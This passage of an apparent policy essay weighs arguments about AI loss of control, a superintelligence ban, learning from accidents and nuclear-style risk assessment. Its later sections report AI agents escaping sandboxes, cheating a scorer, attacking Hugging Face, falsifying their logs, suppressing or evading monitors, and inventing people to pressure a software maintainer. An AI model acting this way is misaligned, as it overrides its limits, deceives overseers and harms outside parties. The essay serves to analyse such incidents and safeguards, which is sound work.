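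Hired soldiers are probably the closest human parallel, because their employers armed them on purpose and came to depend on them. But a list of mutinies leaves out the soldiers who stayed loyal, such as the Swiss Guard, which has served the popes for five centuries without seizing the Vatican. Nobody can say how often hired soldiers turn on their employers without counting both groups.

Some of the most useful precedents for this side of the argument involve ordinary software. In August 2012 an error at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, set off a program that lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while staff watching the screens tried to work out how to stop it. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o, users protested until the company brought it back. Neither system was trying to resist, so these cases show that people can lose control of software through speed or dependence alone.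 Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still hold that AI is a normal technology.

Comparisons with machines are better founded because they concern real software and its owners, but that software was not trying to defeat anyone. Comparisons with conquerors and species do involve an opponent, but they take its motives from human history or evolution. These comparisons become much more relevant if training gives AI systems lasting aims of their own. The behaviour of AI agents in 2026 is better evidence about whether it does than anything in the Spanish conquest of Mexico.

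### From no precedent to a prohibition

Many people who accept the argument conclude that nobody should build superintelligence for now. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for the prohibition that Tegmark defended against Ball. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly backed it. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

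The supporters had different reasons. Tegmark said that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders worried that workers would depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. Only Mullen's reason relies on the five steps. The broad support matters politically, but it does not mean that all the supporters accept Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

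Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but merely a request for adequate safety measures. On his reading, people who think no precedent fits end up asking for something quite close to approval before release, except that it would apply before development and set a much higher bar. An agency can approve a drug while some scientists object, whereas the statement requires a broad consensus and does not specify who would decide that one existed.

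Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both called for pacing AI development, which would give safety research time to catch up, as The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) explains. Miotti wants a ban instead, and argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that pacing would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. That claim is too strong, because a slower pace would reduce the threat if researchers used the extra time to learn how to control such systems. Pacing would be useless only if they made no progress, and in that case a ban could never safely end.

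Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. He urged the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted in Common Dreams, noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

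### What a ban might cost

Ball mainly objects that a law has to define what it bans. He imagined legislators allowing GPT-6 and then deciding that GPT-7, which in his example is a superb but harmless mathematician and lawyer, was too frightening. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, says that no technical, scientific or legal definition of superintelligence exists and that a broad ban would stop AI models from improving at all. He then defines it himself as the point where models surpass the smartest humans alive, so the difficulty is presumably in measuring when models reach that point.

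Tegmark replied that the statement was vague on purpose. He said the public first agreed that there should be a law against child pornography, and experts then worked out what counted as a child and as pornography. He also pointed to a paper he had written with Hendrycks and others that measures progress towards AGI, meaning AI that roughly matches humans across the board. It scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. So people can build a scale, but a court needs a specific threshold, and this scale stops at human level. Tegmark's other solution, requiring makers to rule out listed harms, avoids the need to define superintelligence but is no longer a ban on it.

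How much a ban would stop depends on how legislators write it. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, so Raus's complaint largely applies to it, at least during the pause. Miotti's nonprofit has drafted a narrower bill, which he says would leave other AI development alone.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, warns that a ban could deprive humanity of tools it needs against pandemics, asteroids and climate change. Tegmark thinks controllable tools could provide most such benefits, and gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human but does little else. Even if some benefits require superintelligence, the only loss from a delay is the harm that occurs in the meantime. Suppose superintelligence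 would remove other existential risks of 0.1% a year. A 20-year delay would then add about two percentage points of risk, and would be worthwhile on that measure if it reduced the risk of losing control by more than two points. Tegmark's estimate of that risk is high enough that a delay easily could, but Ball's is too low for any delay to do so. This calculation excludes deaths from diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, which also count against a delay.

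Ball also objects to the condition for lifting the ban. He argued that someone would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence in a confined setting to establish that it is safe, because researchers cannot do so by speculation. Only an officially approved group could do that, so it would have a monopoly, perhaps as a global cartel of governments. He fears tyranny more than losing a race to China.

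This is a strong objection to a permanent ban with one exempt laboratory. Supporters could answer that much safety research can be done on weaker systems, and that the exemption could wait many years. They also fear concentrated power. Tegmark said that people like Sanders opposed superintelligence partly because it would give enormous power to a small group in San Francisco. Power might therefore become concentrated either way, in a public body under a ban or in a company without one.

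The two sides also disagree about China. Raus expects it to ignore a ban. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, thinks agreement is possible because no country has an interest in losing control of its own military systems. Tegmark repeated a story from Elon Musk, who met senior Chinese officials in 2023 and warned them that a superintelligence built in China would run the country instead of the Communist Party. Tegmark said China issued its first AI regulations within a month. A second-hand story about one meeting is weak evidence, though the motive it describes is plausible.

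### Does the definition assume the danger?

In his closing statement, Ball said that in debates about AI doom, one side usually assumes its conclusion. He said that one version of superintelligence implies bad things, but that assuming anyone will build it is a big leap. He could imagine many futures in which people thrive alongside systems that outdo them at intellectual work.

The charge fits Miotti's article, which defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous AI systems that can outcompete humanity and that "no human can control". That definition already includes the danger, but a ban based on it would not stop the companies it was aimed at, because each could say that it was building something controllable. The charge also partly fits Yudkowsky and Soares, who break intelligence down into predicting the world and steering it. By their definition, a superintelligence would be better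 than people at steering the world, but the definition leaves open where it would steer.

The charge largely does not apply to the Statement on Superintelligence. Its preamble describes a system that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, without mentioning aims or control. Planning, persuasion and computer security are cognitive tasks, so such a system would probably be able to defeat its overseers if it tried. The definition does not settle whether it would try. Ball's imagined GPT-7 might not meet the description, because a model can be the world's best mathematician and lawyer and still be bad at organising a coup. A government that had banned superintelligence would still need some way to check whether a model qualified.

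## Can society learn from accidents before one is irreversible?

People usually make technology safe by building it, seeing how it goes wrong and fixing it. That stops working if nobody can undo a failure. Tegmark accepts that this approach worked well for most of history. In Shapira's debate, he said that people discovered fire first and later came up with fire codes, extinguishers and fire engines. Drivers died before governments introduced seat belts, traffic lights and speed limits.

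His objection is that science keeps making technology more powerful, and above some threshold even one mistake is too many, so learning from mistakes becomes a bad strategy. He puts hydrogen bombs above the threshold, since nobody would sell them in supermarkets and wait until after a nuclear winter to write the rules. Nor can he start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory just by promising to be careful, partly because he could never pay for the damage. He puts superintelligence above the threshold too. But he thinks most AI, including self-driving cars and AlphaFold, is below it, and he is content to handle those systems with liability and gradual repair.

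Nuclear weapons complicate the threshold because the same technology can produce both survivable and irreversible accidents. In 1966 an American bomber carrying hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and two of the bombs scattered plutonium over the countryside. Another bomber crashed near Thule in Greenland in 1968, after which the US Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. The Americans learned from these accidents because they were survivable. Whether society can learn before an irreversible accident depends greatly on the proportion of each kind.

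Ball replied that people who sit around thinking about risks tend to overstate them, because they imagine AI as a meteor striking a society that stays as it was. He said that anyone who had seen today's generative AI five years earlier would have guessed that elections were finished, the media destroyed and software engineers out of work, but people adapted.

Ball has a point about social effects, but forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Tegmark recalled that six years earlier, most professors he knew had thought machines were probably decades away from mastering language. Adaptation also takes time. Newspapers and political parties had several years to get used to chatbots, but an accident that unfolded over a weekend would leave little time to adapt. Precautions such as securing servers can still make such an accident less likely to be irreversible. Ball gives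 a reason to expect some help from these precautions, but no way to estimate how much.

### Ten accidents

A simple model can illustrate what the two men disagree about, though it is only an illustration. Suppose that society adopts adequate rules after a fixed number of serious accidents, and that each accident has the same probability q of being irreversible, independently of the others. If it takes ten accidents, the chance that none of them is irreversible is (1 − q)^10. The table also shows the chance if society learns after fewer or more accidents.

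| Probability that an accident is irreversible (q) | Chance of surviving 3 accidents | 10 accidents | 30 accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.97% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% |

If the chance q that any one accident is irreversible is 0.01%, waiting to learn from accidents is quite safe, and a government that rushed would risk bad rules for almost no gain. If q is 10%, waiting for ten accidents is more likely than not to end in disaster. Comparing AI to cars assumes that q is practically zero, since no crash can put an end to road safety work, while comparing it to hydrogen bombs assumes that q is high. We can't learn the value of q for AI from either comparison.

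We would learn q, the chance that an accident is irreversible, only slowly from experience. Even after ten reversible accidents in a row, q could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The record is also biased, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Tegmark made this point when Ball said that the evidence for extinction was unpersuasive.

The value of q may also change as AI improves. Suppose it is 0.1% for the first accident and doubles with each one after that. Society then has a 97% chance of getting through the first five accidents, which would make the record look reassuring, but only a 28% chance of getting through the first ten.

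The model leaves out Ball's worry that early rules may be bad and hard to change. In the model, any rule adopted before the first accident counts as a success, even if it is useless. Someone who thinks early rules are usually useless will therefore want to wait longer than the table suggests, though not indefinitely.

### Where the estimates come from

Ball puts the chance of catastrophe at about 0.01%, and Tegmark puts it at over 90% without regulation. If these are the total risks over ten accidents, q is about 0.001% for Ball and more than 20% for Tegmark.

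Ball's figure rests mainly on an argument about incentives. He told 80,000 Hours that businesses are the most successful conquerors of modern times, because war is expensive and destroys value. An AI that wanted power would probably try to create a lot of wealth. He also expects physical limits to slow any takeover. The American military has trouble adopting AI, and some of its nuclear submarines are due to stay in service until the 2050s.

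This is a reason to doubt that a system that still depends on human customers would attempt a sudden, violent takeover, but it is less reassuring about what the system would do once it no longer needed them. Ball remarked that if he is right, a world where alignment has been solved will be very hard to distinguish from one where it hasn't, because AI will be creating wealth in both. Years of profitable, well-behaved AI would then be weak evidence that alignment had been solved.

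In the debate he added that he did not think OpenAI, Google or their rivals would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide would not have released it either if they had known what it would do.

Tegmark's figure comes partly from a paper he wrote with three graduate students. They modelled a popular plan for controlling superintelligence, in which people supervise an AI that supervises a stronger one, and so on. In their most optimistic scenario, he said, control failed 92% of the time. That is the failure rate of one method in a mathematical model. The chance that people actually lose control also depends on whether anyone builds a superintelligence, whether it resists, and whether researchers find a better method first. Tegmark invited people to publish better ideas. He also said he was quite optimistic overall, because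 he expects governments to step in.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. AI catastrophe has no past cases and no comparable theory, so the estimates rest on personal judgement, which nobody can check for an event that has never happened.

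The essay in Breakthrough Journal makes the related complaint that seemingly precise claims about catastrophe often hide odd assumptions. Its example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. RAND ruled out human extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that an AI could cause extinction by secretly producing huge quantities of potent greenhouse gases. The essay objects that an AI able to take over that much industry in secret could presumably make more warheads too. It also argues that extinction is the wrong standard for safety, since a nuclear war that killed billions would be unthinkable even if the species survived.

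Minutes after Ball gave a probability of 0.01% in the debate, Shapira summed up the disagreement as "0.1% versus 90%", and neither guest corrected him. I doubt anyone can tell 0.01% from 0.1% by intuition, but if the catastrophe were extinction, the first would mean about 800,000 expected deaths and the second about eight million.

A government that rejects the estimates still has to decide whether to wait, and waiting makes sense only if q is low. But it can favor measures that help across most of the range of q. For example, requiring companies to report their accidents should reduce the number of accidents needed to learn a lesson. In the table, going from ten accidents to three raises the chance of survival from 90% to 97% if q is 1%, and from 35% to 73% if q is 10%.

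### Paying for the worst case

Ball concedes that liability works badly for tail risks, since a company worth $1 trillion could pay only 1% of a $100 trillion loss. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A company of that size would be able to pay even less than its valuation suggests, because investors would pay very little for its shares after such a disaster. Liability also requires a defendant whom courts can reach, a problem Ball illustrated to 80,000 Hours by joking about suing al-Qaeda over a pandemic caused by a terrorist.

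Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Insurers would not cover the worst reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability. Each operator now buys about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, later amendments require all U.S. operators to pay into a pool, up to roughly $158 million for each reactor they own. Together, the insurance and the pool provide about $16 billion. Above that, the industry owes nothing, and Congress has undertaken to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

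The pool gives every operator a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, and it protects victims if the responsible company goes bankrupt. The pool has been large enough so far, and insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But the cap weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents, since the industry pays the same for $20 billion of damage as for $200 billion.

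A similar pool for AI would help most with accidents of moderate size. If an agent shut down a hospital network for a week, the victims could collect even from a small developer, and the large developers would have a reason to watch the small ones. The pool would do little in the extreme case. Five companies worth $1 trillion each could pay at most 5% of $100 trillion in damage, and a $16 billion pool would cover 0.016%. The case for capping AI companies' liability is also weaker. Congress capped nuclear liability to attract investors to an industry that might not otherwise have existed, whereas AI companies are raising enormous sums without a cap. Reactors also still need a licence under Price-Anderson, so the pool didn't replace approval.

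Courts can do more than award damages, though. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, calling the company's conduct a public nuisance. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint as one violation, the total would be $200,000, very little for a company of OpenAI's size, but courts can count violations much more broadly. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

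Only the request for a court order bears on irreversible harm. The state is asking a judge to act on a small accident to prevent a larger one, so the request doesn't depend on OpenAI being able to pay for the larger one. But the process is slow. The state filed four months after the attack, and the case has only begun.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acted within weeks. It stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then let individual kinds of work resume after checking them. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI attributed the pause to the July attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

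Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new safeguards, which include software that inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitored work takes 20% more computing power as a result. That is a much larger commitment than investigating the attack, which outside experts estimate cost $4 million to $15 million in computing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

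The arrangement had its first serious test on 20 September, when a research model in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an alert came after 15 minutes, well inside the target, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours more. If the August rule applied to that run, as it seems to have, the alert system worked as required but people were slow to respond.

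OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, this time without internet access. The exercise also exposed a dangerous bug in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web uses, so other companies benefited too.

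In late September OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had tried to make the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described that choice as a trade-off. A plausible side effect is that the model persists when it should stop and ask.

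### What governments did

Governments responded mostly by asking questions. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations, and called for hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). By the end of September the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies, according to Walker (*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). The European Commission's AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after deciding that the information they had volunteered was not enough (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, citing Euronews). Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

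In November, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over fears that uncontrolled agents had gained access to banks. The investigation will not necessarily lead to charges, according to *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

All these inquiries depend on what the companies disclose. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, quoted in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the material OpenAI produced in response to subpoenas included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging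 Face hack*) that it had dealt constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has tested the complaint's allegations. A company's own engineers can still learn something from incidents it doesn't disclose, but regulators and rival laboratories can't.

Most of the 80 cases would count as accidents under the definition used here, since OpenAI evidently regained control. They also give reason to be cautious about the model's figure of ten. If all of them were serious, society has already had many more than ten serious accidents and is still arguing about the rules. It seems more likely that most were trivial, in which case they are little evidence of how often a serious accident would be irreversible.

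### Is this learning?

Someone who trusts trial and error can find much to like in this record. OpenAI accepted delays and permanently higher costs, and held back a product during a commercial race. It also used the July attack to build a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its commercial safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Nobody was killed. Ball would presumably see this as society adapting to a new technology, faster than carmakers ever did.

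But the improvement may be narrow. Mint reports that in separate simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain. The two tests cover different situations, so both results can be right. They suggest that OpenAI taught the model not to repeat the July accident but did not remove the general tendency behind it. Tegmark used thalidomide to make a similar point.

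The pauses were also short, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end each one. The company says it will slow down or stop whenever it cannot sufficiently safeguard a system, and it cites the August pause as proof. The September escape came about a month after it announced the new controls. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

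On 17 November, the day after California sued, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg notes that this was less than two months after the company scrapped version 6.1 and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The new model is OpenAI's first release with a "High" rating for its ability to improve AI systems. In OpenAI's published tests, it was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the faults that had held back 6.1. OpenAI compared both versions with GPT-6 Astra but not with each other, so the fault may be milder in the new model.

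OpenAI has used two comparisons that are hard to reconcile. It called the July attack a "warning shot", which implies that the next one may hit. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist have likened AI safety to seat belts, traffic laws and better roads, which were never meant to stop people from driving. Seat belts are the right model if there will be many crashes and people can survive nearly all of them.

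Learning from accidents also requires noticing them, which is getting harder. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights two more results from the November tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. He accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular escape attempts for now, but he expects monitoring the reasoning to lose most of its value where it matters most. A monitor raised the alert on 20 September. If a later model can avoid triggering such alerts, its first small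 accidents may go unrecorded, and engineers will have nothing to learn from before a large one.

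## Does safety engineering work on a system that acts by itself?

Some industries work out how a large accident could happen before they have one. American companies were running dozens of big nuclear reactors before the fuel in any of them melted. Engineers had no meltdowns to count, so they calculated the risk from smaller failures that they could count. If the same method worked for AI, a company could show that a system was safe enough without waiting for accidents.

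### How engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown

The method is called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts first list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. For each event, they list the barriers that would have to fail before the fuel overheated. They estimate how often each barrier fails, mostly from records of similar pumps, valves and generators. Then they multiply the probabilities along each path to damage and add the results to get the total risk.

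Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside electricity once in 20 years. Its emergency generators all fail to start one time in 1,000, and in a tenth of those failures nobody restores power before the core overheats. That path damages the core once in 200,000 years. If the analysts find 20 paths about as likely as this one, the total risk of core damage is about once in 10,000 years.

The MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen led the first full study of this kind for the US government, which published it in 1975. The study estimated the risk at about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Reviewers later concluded that it had understated its uncertainty. But it had also warned that small leaks and operators' mistakes mattered more than the giant pipe break designers had concentrated on. Four years later, a small leak and operators' mistakes caused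 the accident at Three Mile Island.

The usual American benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years is guidance, although Tegmark presented it as law in the debate with Ball. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy statement under which a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. It later accepted one in 10,000 as a working benchmark for that goal. The statute requires "adequate protection" of the public and gives no number. Tegmark was closer to the truth about the burden of proof, since the Commission has required companies to submit a risk assessment with a new reactor design, though it has not set a fixed pass mark.

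The accident record is roughly in line with the benchmark but cannot confirm it. American power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, with one badly damaged core at a large plant, Three Mile Island. At 95% confidence, that is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 900 and one in 200,000 reactor-years. Worldwide, there have been three large accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one in 7,000. Because three reactors melted down at Fukushima, the rate is one in 4,000 if each of the five damaged cores is counted separately.

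Even a proven rate of one in 10,000 a year would be a poor target for superintelligence. A reactor core can be damaged without hurting anyone outside the plant, and the containment building at Three Mile Island kept nearly all the radioactivity in. An AI system with the same annual chance of permanently escaping human control would have about a 1% chance of doing so within a century.

### When barriers fail together

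The two counts for Fukushima differ because its reactors did not fail independently. One tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies of all three.

Suppose a plant has three barriers, each of which fails once in 100 trials. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million trials. But if a single cause, such as a flood, also defeats all three once in 1,000 trials, the risk rises to about 1 in 1,000, which is roughly 1,000 times higher. Adding a fourth barrier hardly helps if the flood defeats that one too.

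Nuclear engineers learned early that one accident can disable several safety systems at once. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and accidentally set fire to the material around some cables. The fire disabled several emergency cooling systems that were meant to be independent, because their cables ran close together. Operators cooled the core by other means, and regulators later required plants to keep such cables apart.

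Fires and floods get past a series of barriers only when the barriers happen to fail at the same time. If a valve sticks on Monday and someone repairs it on Tuesday, a pump that breaks on Wednesday does no harm. An AI agent can get past one barrier, keep the access it has gained and start on the next. If each of three barriers fails once in 100 attempts, the agent needs about 300 attempts on average, rather than the million it would need if all three had to fail at once. Several agents that share what they find can divide those attempts among themselves.

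The agent's skill can also cause several barriers to fail together. Engineers estimate how well each barrier holds by testing it against the models they have. If the next model is much better at finding flaws than they expected, they will have overestimated every barrier. A model that recognises tests can likewise make the test results for every barrier unreliable. Barriers that look separate on a diagram may depend on the same administrator's account or the same piece of software, and a system that keeps searching may eventually find that shared weakness.

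Detection makes up for much of this. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the effort, the agent gets through all three barriers about one time in eight. If the chance is 10%, it gets through about one time in 1,300. Both figures assume that staff respond to the alarm at once and that the agent cannot learn to avoid it.

### What the agents did at OpenAI

The July break-in at Hugging Face involved this kind of shared weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate its test agents from each other and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions through flaws in the same internal service, which supplied them with software packages. They left messages for each other on it and made it fetch things from the internet for them.

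Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

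The agents were working on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve their scores.

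Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical, and left. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's machines until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that post as authorisation.

This is a problem for plans that use one AI to check another. On missile crews, two officers must act together, which helps because they are unlikely to go wrong at the same moment for the same reason. Two copies of a model have had the same training, so they may make the same mistake, and in July a message from one agent could change what another did.

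Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. But a monitor or an investigator may rely on the same transcript, and a false entry could then mislead them too.

### What the agents did in the British tests

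Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions in which agents left the exercise and targeted real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos rate of about one run in five is not reliable, because some agents reused accounts and materials that earlier ones had left behind.

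In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

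To measure what the models could do, AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents did not break out of anything. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because the exercise itself was not being monitored.

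METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by the large developers' AI agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The cases include both faked results and escapes, so they show that agents misbehave repeatedly but not how dangerous the misbehaviour usually is.

### Bad configuration or a new kind of agency?

The essay in Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It compares their behaviour to human learning, since people also repeat dishonest behaviour that is rewarded. OpenAI's findings support this account. Complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of task, and found that running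 it with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

The British runs fit less neatly. In some of them, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as one it could complete only by breaking the rules. But AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because other agents broke the rules when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also cannot tell how far the agents believed their targets were real rather than part of a fictional exercise. An agent that believed the exercise was fictional would be less worrying, even though its targets were real.

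Bad configuration explains why the agents looked for another way to succeed, but not how they found one. In July, some agents looked for flaws, others looked for passwords and others coordinated, a division of labour that nobody at OpenAI had planned. A badly set up pump leaks or stops, but it does not find a second fault elsewhere in the plant and use it.

A safety engineer doesn't need to settle whether a system has volition. A calculation that assumes safeguards fail independently is wrong if the system searches for gaps in them, whatever drives the search. So the Breakthrough reading is probably right about the cause but too reassuring about the remedy. AI companies will keep making configuration mistakes, as every industry does, and the damage from each will depend on what the agents can do with it.

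### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Sociologists have argued since the Three Mile Island accident about whether an organisation can keep such mistakes rare and small. In that accident, a valve stuck open, but a control-room light made it look closed. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply it needed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have such accidents however careful their staff are. These systems have "interactive complexity", meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. They are also "tightly coupled", so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices may make things worse, because each one adds new connections. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

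The weeks before the July attack resemble one of his cases. Early that month, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out OpenAI's package service. The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' message board. The people leading the response did not know about the board, although another team had seen agents posting messages in late May. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

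Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, drew the opposite lesson from other organisations. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which had run dangerous operations for years with remarkably few accidents. Scholars call these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can halt flight operations. Crews train constantly, and officers reward people who admit mistakes.

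By that standard, OpenAI's failure in July was one of management. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. It already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. It has since made clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. During the escape on 20 September, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the July records through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with the July incident in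 mind, so the replay is weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar attack.

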